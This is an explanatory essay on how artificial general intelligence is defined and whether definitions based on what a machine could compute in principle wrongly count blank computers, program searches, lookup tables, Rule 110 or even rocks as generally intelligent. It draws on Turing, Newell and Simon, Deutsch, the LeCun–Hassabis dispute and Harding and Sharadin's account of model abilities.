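# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and whether they exclude trivial cases

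## General intelligence, universal computers and the cases a definition should exclude

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. A chess program can only play chess, while an AGI could also make some progress on tax law or a broken dishwasher. People don't agree on a more precise definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

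Some definitions tie general intelligence to what a system could learn or compute in principle, given enough time and memory. Critics object that any ordinary computer would then qualify, so the term would no longer distinguish between systems. Whether they are right depends on what a computer can do in principle, which logicians worked out in the 1930s, and on which systems the term should exclude.

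### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not be conscious, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

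The phrase was then invented a second time. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines of broad, human-level ability, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI, as he explained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explained that the editors passed over "strong AI", the label the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, because its opposite, "weak AI", was a poor name for Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

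The new term appeared when Deep Blue was much on people's minds. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that it appealed to researchers who felt that colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while training computers to master single games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research then, heard it as a put-down of everybody else's work, some of which later proved useful to the broader project. Both accounts contrast broadly capable machines with narrower work, but neither specifies how many tasks a system must handle to count as general, how well it must do them, or with what resources.

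Definitions fill those gaps in different ways. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) sets out two definitions that do not mention humans. For Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence is an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. For Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, it is adaptation with limited resources. A machine that takes a billion years to choose each move could meet Legg and Hutter's definition, but it would be a poor candidate under Wang's. The disagreement also matters for policy. Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI.

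Part of the difficulty in defining AGI is that people use the term for two different quantities, generality and level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), shows that these vary independently by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, whereas the models could barely write a paragraph but would attempt almost any request. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Others reserve the term for machines far above the human level.

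### What a universal computer is

The words "in principle" have an exact meaning here, which goes back to the 1930s, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote. Logicians wanted to know which results such a person could reach by following instructions alone, and they called a procedure of that kind an effective method. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions that produce the result in a finite number of steps, and a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

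Alan Turing replaced the clerk with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions that fixes what to write and which way to move. For example, a machine with only two instructions can add one to a number. The number three is written on the tape as three strokes, and the head starts on the leftmost. If the head reads a stroke, it leaves it and moves right. If it reads an empty square, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. This turns three into four, and the same table turns any *n* into *n* + 1. A function is computable if some Turing machine works out its value for every input. Adding one is computable, and so is the function that takes *n* to the *n*th decimal digit of π, though it needs a much longer table.

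Each machine described so far computes one function. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all of them. To add one to three, the universal machine is given a tape that holds the adding machine's two-line table, in code, followed by three strokes. It reads the table, looks up what the adding machine would do at each step, does it, and leaves four strokes. If the code is replaced with that of the π machine, the same device computes digits of π without being rebuilt. Such a machine, called a universal computer, can carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory.

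The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning anything a rote worker could do. It is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea that doesn't allow the usual kind of proof. The evidence for it is still strong. Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and others tried to make the idea precise in quite different terms, and every attempt picked out the same set of functions. Post nevertheless objected when Church presented the match as a definition, because he thought a definition would hide a hypothesis that people ought to keep checking. The same objection applies easily to definitions of intelligence.

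A universal computer cannot compute every function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), explains that the instruction tables of all possible Turing machines can be listed one after another, so there are only as many machines as there are whole numbers. There are too many functions on the whole numbers to list this way, so most of them cannot be computed by any Turing machine. Turing also showed that no machine can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some"), whether it is a theorem.

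Real computers fall short of Turing's ideal machine because their memory is finite, whereas his tape is endless. A laptop's owner can add another disk, but she cannot keep doing so forever. Sixteen gigabytes of working memory hold about 137 billion bits, which allow an enormous but finite number of internal states, and calculating enough digits of π will exhaust the space for the working. Within that limit, the laptop is universal. A person with a pencil is universal in the same sense, because she can follow any instruction table by rote for as long as she has paper and is willing to continue.

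In their theory of computation, Turing and Church set out to describe work that takes no insight to carry out. Whether a machine can compute something is therefore a separate question from whether it shows any intelligence in doing so. A long series of steps that need no insight may still add up to something clever.

### Imitating exactly and merely simulating

In *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two properties that are conflated in loose talk of machines that "can compute anything". An abstract machine is Turing-universal if, for every Turing machine, there is a string of bits that makes it imitate that machine exactly from then on, without any translation. Turing-completeness is a weaker property. A mathematical object is Turing-complete if it can be used to simulate every computable function, even if it doesn't take in or output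 bits. Lambda calculus, Church's notation for functions, is Turing-complete, and people also apply the term to cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules) and video games.

The word "simulate" is the weak spot, because someone has to translate the problem into the formalism and translate the answer back, and no agreed rule limits how much computing the translator may do. Demski illustrates this with π, whose digits are fixed and do not depend on any input. Mathematicians believe but have not proved that every finite string of digits appears somewhere in π. If they are right, a translator who may compute freely can search the digits for whatever answer he wants and say that π supplied it. On a generous reading, this makes π Turing-complete, even though the translator did all the computing. Demski thinks that sensible rules would block the obvious cheats but leave some ambiguity.

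Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining computation. Suppose a rock in the morning sun passes through four rising temperatures. If these are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has "computed" what a simple logic gate computes when its output feeds back into it. Some philosophers require each state to cause the next, which excludes the rock because the sun causes its temperature changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that even the stricter accounts imply that every physical system performs at least some computation, which many people still find too broad.

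Demski also believes that the distinction matters for learning. A predictor built on a universal Turing machine can lock itself into one program, so it incurs only a fixed loss in learning that program. He argues that a predictor built on lambda calculus cannot lock itself in and does worse. A commenter on the essay doubted this and sketched a lambda-calculus predictor that should do as well, so the point is best treated as open. Demski admits that the vocabulary is not standard, since many writers use "universal" for both properties. A laptop is programmable in the strict sense, apart from its limited memory, so the worry that a definition of intelligence would count it as generally intelligent does not depend on a trick of translation like the one with π.

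### Five trivial cases

A trivial case is a system that meets the wording of a definition of general intelligence although almost nobody would call it intelligent. The simplest example is a blank computer, a working general-purpose computer with no program for the tasks in question. It does nothing when shown a chess position. But if general intelligence means being able in principle to compute anything, the blank computer qualifies, because a program exists that would make it play chess.

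Exhaustive program search solves a problem by running every possible program until one produces a solution. Bennett describes a simpler method of the same kind, a route planner that tries every one-turn route, then every two-turn route, and so on, until one reaches the destination. He grants that any problem can in theory be treated as a search, but adds that searching a large space of possibilities takes a lot of computation. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs that are 100 bits long, and a machine that tested a billion billion every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Even if it were fast, the method would look stupid, because it tries the same programs in the same order whatever the problem is and learns nothing from near misses.

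A lookup table stores an answer for every possible input and does no computation beyond finding the right one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table that could hold a conversation. Its replies might be excellent, but whoever filled in the table would have done the thinking beforehand.

Some definitions involve an agent, which is the system being judged, and an environment, which the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. These definitions must account for agents that act at random or always do the same thing. Such agents ignore what they observe, which is a clear sign that they lack intelligence, but they still succeed sometimes. For example, an agent that always turns left does well in every maze with its exit on the left. A definition that adds up success over many environments will give this agent some credit. Such a definition therefore needs a minimum score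 for intelligence.

The bundle of narrow programs is the hardest of the five cases to dismiss. Imagine a box containing a chess engine, a calculator, a translator and a route planner, with a switch that sends each request to the right program. The box covers several fields, and one could keep adding programs for years. It seems unintelligent because no program helps any other, and a request outside the list gets no answer. But serious designs for general intelligence also have separate parts. Bennett surveys architectures with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, and Musser notes that current language models use other modules where they are weak. It is not obvious at what point between the box and those designs the parts begin to work as one system.

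### Two ways for a definition to fail

A definition that includes the blank computer is too broad. The natural remedy is to add requirements, but if they are too strict, they exclude human beings, the only creatures most people would agree are generally intelligent. We therefore have to check which of the five trivial cases each definition includes and whether an ordinary person still meets it.

Goertzel called the "general" in AGI problematic because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others, so none will ever be totally general. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists at all, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that different abilities can conflict: young children learn quickly because their minds are still changing, and for the same reason they are poor at long-term planning. If "general" means equally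 good at everything, she must be right, so a usable definition has to require less than that.

Comparing machines with people does not remove the difficulty either. No single person outperforms other people at most economically valuable work, so an individual human would fall short of the standard in OpenAI's charter. This is a minor flaw in the charter, which sets a target for machines, but it makes the standard a poor definition of general intelligence itself. Requiring a system to be compact and to learn from little data also risks excluding humans. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and that it would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less. Exhaustive program search fails that standard, but so do humans if one takes the comparison literally.

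Some authors accept that their definition admits a trivial case, arguing that the intuition against it is mistaken or concerns something other than intelligence. This is easy for anyone who separates generality from level of ability, because exhaustive program search can then be fully general but too slow to be useful, just as a calculator is fast but narrow. The position is consistent, but it allows a machine to count as general whether or not it can solve a problem while anyone still needs the solution.

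## Defining general intelligence by what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory

Some people use a computability-based definition of general intelligence, which judges a machine by what it could compute or learn with unlimited time and memory. A machine can therefore qualify however long it takes to solve a problem. Versions of the definition differ mainly in how much the machine must do for itself, and this determines which trivial cases count as generally intelligent.

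### A program search that is "technically an AGI"

The bluntest version of this definition appears in the comments under *Tools want to become agents*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Its author had mentioned plans to talk to AGI designers, and a reader asked who these designers could be, since nobody had publicly built an AGI. Another commenter answered that half a dozen projects already had working implementations, including OpenCog, Soar and ACT-R. Someone else asked whether these were actual AGIs or only attempts to build one.

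One commenter defined AGI as the ability to adapt to any new environment or task. By that standard, two systems were narrow because neither could do the other's job: Google's image software, which had formed the concept of a cat from unlabeled pictures, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner that could steer around a baby. The commenter did count a program that can change its own source code as an AGI, because it would eventually arrive at code that suited any goal, whether by introspection or by random mutation.

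OpenCog, the open-source project led by Goertzel, had a process of this kind at its core. Its component MOSES scores a population of small programs on a goal, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. The commenter concluded that OpenCog was "technically an AGI". The memory and special-purpose parts its designers planned to add would only make the process faster and more like human thinking. To qualify, the system did not have to reach human level, as long as it could master a task given enough processing power and time.

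One participant cited Wikipedia's definition, on which an AGI could perform any intellectual task that a human can, and objected that nobody had shown OpenCog would eventually do so. Someone proposed giving OpenCog a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The commenter said this would prove nothing, since a general intelligence might do things better than people but differently. Another participant complained that the commenter had trivialized the word "general" by letting a system count as general just for doing whatever it can do.

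This complaint misreads the definition, since adapting to any task is a lot to require, but it is fair about how the definition works in practice. If OpenCog fails at a task, its defender can always say that it needed more time, so no failure would count against it. The commenter also claimed to be using "AGI" as the AI community first had, but Gubrud's 1997 paper compared AGI with the human brain in both complexity and speed.

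The word "eventually" also assumes that the search doesn't get stuck on a local maximum, meaning a program that every small change makes worse although a much better one exists further away. The commenter mentioned this condition only in passing and called it a software engineering problem. In principle, it can be solved by giving every possible program some fixed chance, however small, of turning up at each step. The search will then find the right program sooner or later, provided that it can recognize success. But the guarantee comes from trying programs blindly, which is what makes exhaustive program search look stupid.

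Elsewhere on the forum, a defender of much the same view proposed a way to find the essential core of an AGI. It starts with a diagram of a complete human-level design and removes, one at a time, any part that the remaining parts could rebuild, given suitable inputs and processing power, until no more can be removed. The defender expected this to leave a small set of learning methods that would be slow at first and improve themselves. With unlimited time, though, a bare program search could rebuild every other part, so it would be the only part left.

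A critic in that discussion doubted that self-modification was much of an achievement, since the hard part was getting a machine to reason about code. Programs in Lisp, a language from the late 1950s, can treat their own code as data and rewrite it, but Lisp did not lead to AGI.

### Symbol systems and universal explainers

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had connected general intelligence with universal machines decades earlier. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

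Newell and Simon used "symbols" to mean physical patterns, which a system combines into larger expressions. The system also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, and the system can use it to act on the object or to adjust its own behavior to the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can carry out, as a computer does with a stored program. Newell and Simon recognized that such a system is a kind of universal machine.

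Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system has sufficient means for general intelligent action does not imply that every laptop is generally intelligent. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system could be organized further to show general intelligence, and a blank computer has not yet been organized in this way. Their standard for general intelligent action was fairly modest, and ordinary people meet it. The action must have the same scope as human action and suit the system's goals and surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

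Limited resources were central to the rest of the lecture. Newell and Simon argued that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating possible solutions and using what they know to decide what to try next. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a player who looks six moves ahead, counting both sides, faces nearly two billion sequences. Newell and Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to keep searches from growing this large. On their account, a machine with unlimited time would not need intelligence, because it could examine every sequence.

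The physicist David Deutsch defines generality by what a mind can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. He thinks slow brains and poor memories don't undermine this claim, because computers can make up for both. He rejects the idea that other minds could understand truths that we never could, even with that help. He argues that this would mean part of the world has no explanation, and he compares the idea to belief in the supernatural.

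Deutsch's argument gives little support for the step from having enough computing power to understanding. A clerk could work through an alien mind's program by hand and write down its theories without understanding any of them. Deutsch can reply that the clerk could then study what she had written, but the dispute is about whether she would always come to understand it.

In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch accepts that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object, including a brain. He infers that AGI is possible and that we lack the program for it. Nobody can write that program yet, he says, because nobody knows how people create explanations. A universal computer without the program is therefore not a universal explainer and fails his definition. Exhaustive program search presumably fails too, since a program that fits the data need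 not explain anything.

Deutsch's definition excludes these cases but is very hard to apply. He argues that behavior alone cannot define AGI, since a brain in a vat, cut off from all inputs and outputs, could still be thinking and creating explanations. Without a theory of how explanations are created, an observer has no sure way to tell a system that creates them from a good imitation.

### LeCun and Hassabis on what "general" means

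In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about this kind of definition. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence was "complete BS", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objected that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because their brains explore the tree of possible moves too slowly and cannot hold enough of it in memory.

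Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite, practical system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, which is how he read the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are approximate Turing machines.

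He also used the chess example as evidence of human generality. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. This is a better argument for human generality than the one from Turing machines because it relies on what people have done with the time and memory they had, and a blank computer has no such achievements. LeCun could still object that people naturally invent things that suit human minds, so their inventions reveal little about what human minds can't do.

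LeCun replied on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He conceded that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper was clearly Turing-complete, but said that person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. To support this, he compared the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each carries a 0 or a 1, then any visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as spotting a cat, is a function from a million bits to one bit. The number of such functions is 2 raised to a power that is itself 301,030 digits long. LeCun assumed that a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each described by 32 bits, which allows at most 2 raised to a 16-digit power different brains. A brain can therefore be set up to compute only a vanishingly small share of the functions.

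In a later paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and his coauthors concede less. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and they deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, as adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans can do neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, they argue, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

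The count is correct, but it applies to every physical device. Even the largest data center in the world can hold only a vanishingly small share of those functions, nearly all of which are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want. If generality required a noticeable share of them, no physical device could be general. LeCun accepts that conclusion, while people who find the word "general" useful will take it as a reason to require less for generality.

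Hassabis's phrase "learning anything computable" has its own problem, because no program that always gives an answer can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Anyone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence that defeats it by running it, writing down the opposite of the digit it predicts, and repeating. This procedure computes the sequence, so the sequence is computable, yet the program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. A different program could predict that sequence perfectly, but the same method would produce another sequence to defeat it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive reasoning.

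No single program can therefore learn everything computable from examples. A universal computer can carry out any computation once it has the right program, but that is a different ability. If supplying the program counts as teaching, even a blank computer can "learn" anything computable. There will always be something that a machine cannot learn if it has to find the program from data. Hassabis may well have meant something looser, such as learning any task that people would care about. That would be a sensible standard, but it would not follow from facts about Turing machines.

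### How little it takes to be universal

Very simple systems can be universal. One example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a single row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. All the cells change at the same moment, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbor is 1, and all other cells stay the same. A row that starts as 0001, with only 0s on either side, becomes 0011, then 0111, then 1101.

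Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal while working for the physicist Stephen Wolfram, and published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). On a suitable repeating background, Rule 110 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. Cook arranged the collisions to carry out a cyclic tag system, a procedure that works on a string of 0s and 1s and a list of words arranged in a loop. Each step deletes the first digit of the string, adds the current word to the end if that digit was 1, and moves on to the next word. For example, if the string is 10 and the current word is 011, one step produces 0011. Cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine, so Rule 110 can as well.

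The proof assumes that the row extends forever in both directions and that somebody has encoded the program in its starting pattern. The second assumption gives critics a reason to credit the programmer with the work. Cook's construction was also extremely slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster one in 2006, but Rule 110 is still impractical for everyday computing.

Hassabis's claim about foundation models has similar support. A language model that reads only a limited amount of text at a time has a fixed number of possible inputs, so it is not a universal computer on its own. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory. A simple outside program fetched text from the memory, passed it to the model as a prompt, and stored the result. Without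 changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, Schuurmans wrote prompts that made it follow the instructions of a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The model always gave its most likely answer, so he could verify the construction by checking a small number of cases.

The language model, one of the largest of its day, contributes little to this result. A table with 30 rows, one for each combination of the fifteen states and two symbols, could have replaced it. The system is universal because it adds unlimited memory and a loop to something that can reliably follow a short list of instructions.

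Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the external memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). The model added its output to the end of a growing text while the portion it could read moved forward. With a single fixed prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. Alex Lewandowski, Marlos Machado and Schuurmans later reported in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) that even untrained models with random weights are capable of universal computation. In their view, training makes a model easier to program. These results support Hassabis on the narrow point that language models can act as Turing machines, but they also make that point much less useful to him, because an untrained model that produces gibberish has the same property.

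### The objection in five steps

None of the participants in these disputes sets out the whole argument that a computability-based definition lets in every computer. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it could perform any computable task, given unlimited time and memory.
2. A system "could perform" a task if there is some program that would make it do so.
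3. For every computable task, there is a program that makes a universal computer perform it.
4. An ordinary general-purpose computer is universal except for its finite memory, and the first premise sets that limit aside.
5. Any general-purpose computer is therefore generally intelligent, even if it is blank.

The third premise is Turing's result, and nobody in these disputes contests it. The fourth is also hard to reject. Brains have finite memory too, so denying that laptops are really universal because their memory is finite would also rule out people. Anyone who wants a definition that includes people but excludes laptops has to reject one of the first two premises.

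The LessWrong commenter would not count a system as general merely because somebody could install the right program on it. The system has to reach that program by changing itself. Hassabis's definition can be read in much the same way, since it refers to learning. This requirement excludes the blank computer and the bundle of narrow programs, because neither adapts. It also excludes a lookup table with fixed entries and an agent that always does the same thing. An agent that acts at random is harder to exclude, because with unlimited time it will produce any finite answer. It is excluded only if the definition also requires the system to recognize the answer and keep it.

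Exhaustive program search still qualifies, because it looks for its own programs and, where a solution can be checked, finds one if one exists. The commenter has changed the conclusion from "any computer is generally intelligent" to "any computer is generally intelligent once someone installs a short search program". This is a small improvement, and the commenter might not object to the new conclusion, having already said that such intelligences exist.

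Under a stricter version, the system must contain a universal component and be able to use it to build and revise models of the world, with no limit on what those models can be about. This would exclude Rule 110 and perhaps a bare program search, but it is less clear what it would include. A critic on LessWrong who tried to treat general intelligence as a yes-or-no property of this sort kept switching between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and language models do.

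LeCun would reject the first premise, because he thinks that what a system could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant. He avoids the conclusion about laptops but also denies that people are generally intelligent. Newell and Simon reject the premise without denying that people are generally intelligent, because they took the scope of human action as their standard and allowed for limits of speed and complexity. Deutsch rejects it because he thinks a system might perform any number of tasks without creating a single explanation.

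In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. His best evidence was Rule 110, which can be stated in two sentences but can do whatever any computer can. He concluded that no fundamental line separates intelligence from other complex computation, so he did not need to exclude simple systems like Rule 110. He was also prepared to take seriously the old saying that the weather has a mind of its own.

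The principle is a somewhat vague conjecture. Logicians have known since the 1950s that some processes are not universal even though no machine can predict their results in every case. The words "almost all" allow for these exceptions but also make the principle hard to refute. Even if it is true, two processes that could compute the same things can differ enormously in how long they take. Wolfram attributes what is special about people to their particular history and purposes. On his view, a meteorologist and the storm she is tracking may perform equally sophisticated computations, and the main difference is that hers are about something people want to know.

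## Whether the ability belongs to the machine or to whoever programs and reads it

The argument that every computer is generally intelligent depends on a loose use of "could". Its second premise is that a system could perform a task if some program would make it do so. The obvious reply is that a blank computer can't play chess until somebody programs it to, just as a lump of clay can't be used as a jug until a potter shapes it into one.

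The reply seems right, but it assumes that we can separate the computer's contribution from the programmer's. People also contribute when they interpret what a machine does, and some philosophers have argued that, under a loose enough interpretation, a rock could count as performing any computation.

### Three senses of "can"

A blank laptop can play chess only in the sense that somebody could program it to. A program that improves by playing against itself can play in a stronger sense, even before its first game, because it could learn without help. A finished chess engine can play now. The premise uses "can" in the weakest of these senses, but people who say a machine can do something usually mean a stronger one.

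Philosophers draw a related distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from a court and has no racquet, but she has the general ability because she has trained and served many times before. ("General" here doesn't refer to the number of tasks.) A laptop with a chess engine and a flat battery is like the player without a racquet. A blank laptop is more like someone who has never learned to play, so it lacks the ability in both senses.

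The encyclopedia also distinguishes abilities from affordances, which are ways someone can act on a thing. For example, a trail is walkable even though it can't walk. The reply can be stated in these terms, since being programmable looks like an affordance of the laptop. But the encyclopedia reserves abilities for agents, and a chess engine may not be an agent either. Anyone who uses this point against the blank laptop has to explain why it doesn't also count against the engine.

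### Harding and Sharadin on what a model can do

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have developed an account of ability for machine-learning models that does not require the models to be agents. They start from what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing each word of the output. A model that fails with one prompt can therefore still count as able to do the task if it reliably succeeds with another. The assumption resembles the premise about computers, with "some set of conditions" in place of "some program".

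Harding and Sharadin object that a model may succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a language model to answer 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was trying to do that task. They use "trying" in a thin sense and offer a test for it. A model that is trying to add should change its answer if the user changes 23 to 24, but not if he writes "plus" instead of "+". A model that repeats 57 on command fails the first check, and one that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second.

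This account deals well with agents that act at random or always do the same thing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM might give any answer that a language model gives, but they hold that very few claims about its abilities are true. The agent that always turns left fails similarly, because it would turn left in any maze.

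The blank laptop is a harder case. With a chess engine installed, it passes the test, because its reply changes accordingly when a piece moves to another square and stays the same when the pieces on the screen change color. If the engine is a background condition, as a prompt is, then the blank laptop can play chess, because there are conditions under which it reliably does. If the engine is part of the system, then the laptop with the engine can play chess, but the blank laptop is a different system and can't.

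Harding and Sharadin faced the same choice with language models. They count only the trained network as the model, and treat the software that prepares its input and selects its output as background. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations should count as part of the model. They do not discuss blank computers, but the rule gives an awkward result for them. If testers install a different program for each task, only the hardware stays fixed, so the abilities to play chess, prepare tax returns and translate would all count as the blank laptop's.

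They could resist this conclusion. They say that building complex software around a model, or fine-tuning it (training it further), creates a new model. They add that needing only a little fine-tuning to succeed is indirect evidence that a model already had the ability. On this view, the amount of help matters, and a chess engine provides a great deal of it.

### A laptop with and without its programmer

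Suppose a delivery firm has a blank laptop and a programmer, and the manager wants the shortest route past forty addresses. The programmer spends two weeks writing a route planner, and the laptop then finds good routes in seconds. A month later, the manager wants customs forms translated from Portuguese. Whether the system can do this depends on whether the programmer counts as part of it.

| System | Can plan routes now | Could learn to translate without outside help | Somebody could program it to translate |
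|---|---|---|---|
| Blank laptop | No | No | Yes |
| Laptop with the route planner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laptop, route planner and programmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system that includes the programmer is generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, but so is the programmer on her own. Replacing one part at a time shows where the ability comes from. Switching to a different laptop would delay the firm by an afternoon, but if someone who can't program replaced the programmer, the laptop would never do anything except plan routes. The laptop supplies speed and memory, while the knowledge of how to do each new task comes from her.

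The same check creates a problem when applied to people. If it is fair to judge the laptop without its programmer, it may seem fair to judge the programmer without her teachers and textbooks. But she would never have learned to program without them, and a person who had never been taught anything could do very little.

A student and a blank computer differ in how much they need to be told. A student reading a textbook fills in gaps, notices misprints and applies worked examples to cases the author never considered. A program for a blank computer has to specify every step, and the computer will carry out any mistake as written. This supports the reply to the objection, but the difference is one of degree. A language model that can translate after one sentence of instruction needs much less help than a blank computer, and perhaps less than a student.

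Another distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between narrow and wide abilities, helps to state what the reply requires. Narrow abilities depend only on a thing's internal makeup, while wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. Two identical blank laptops have the same narrow abilities even if one is on a programmer's desk and the other is in a cupboard. Under a definition based on narrow abilities, the programmer's work therefore doesn't count as an ability of either laptop. But someone still has to decide what counts as internal. Disputes about test harnesses, the software that surrounds a model during a test, depend on that decision.

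### Rocks, walls and the digits of π

A laptop's screen makes its answers easy to read. But the objection becomes much more serious if people may interpret an object's physical states however they like, because a rock might then already be running every program.

Putnam argued for something close to this in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. He considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Putnam groups the rock's states by minute, as *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>7</sub>. He then defines *a* as being in *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>,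 *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>, and *b* as being in *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>, so the rock goes through *abababa* while the automaton goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton without inputs or outputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements all of them.

The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that required programmability or causal relations between states, could probably block this result. But he thought the deeper problem was that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, so nothing is a computer until an observer assigns 0s and 1s to its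 states.

An electronic gate illustrates Searle's point. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if high voltage stands for 0. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses a similar AND/OR example to show that two things can differ in what they compute without differing in what they do.

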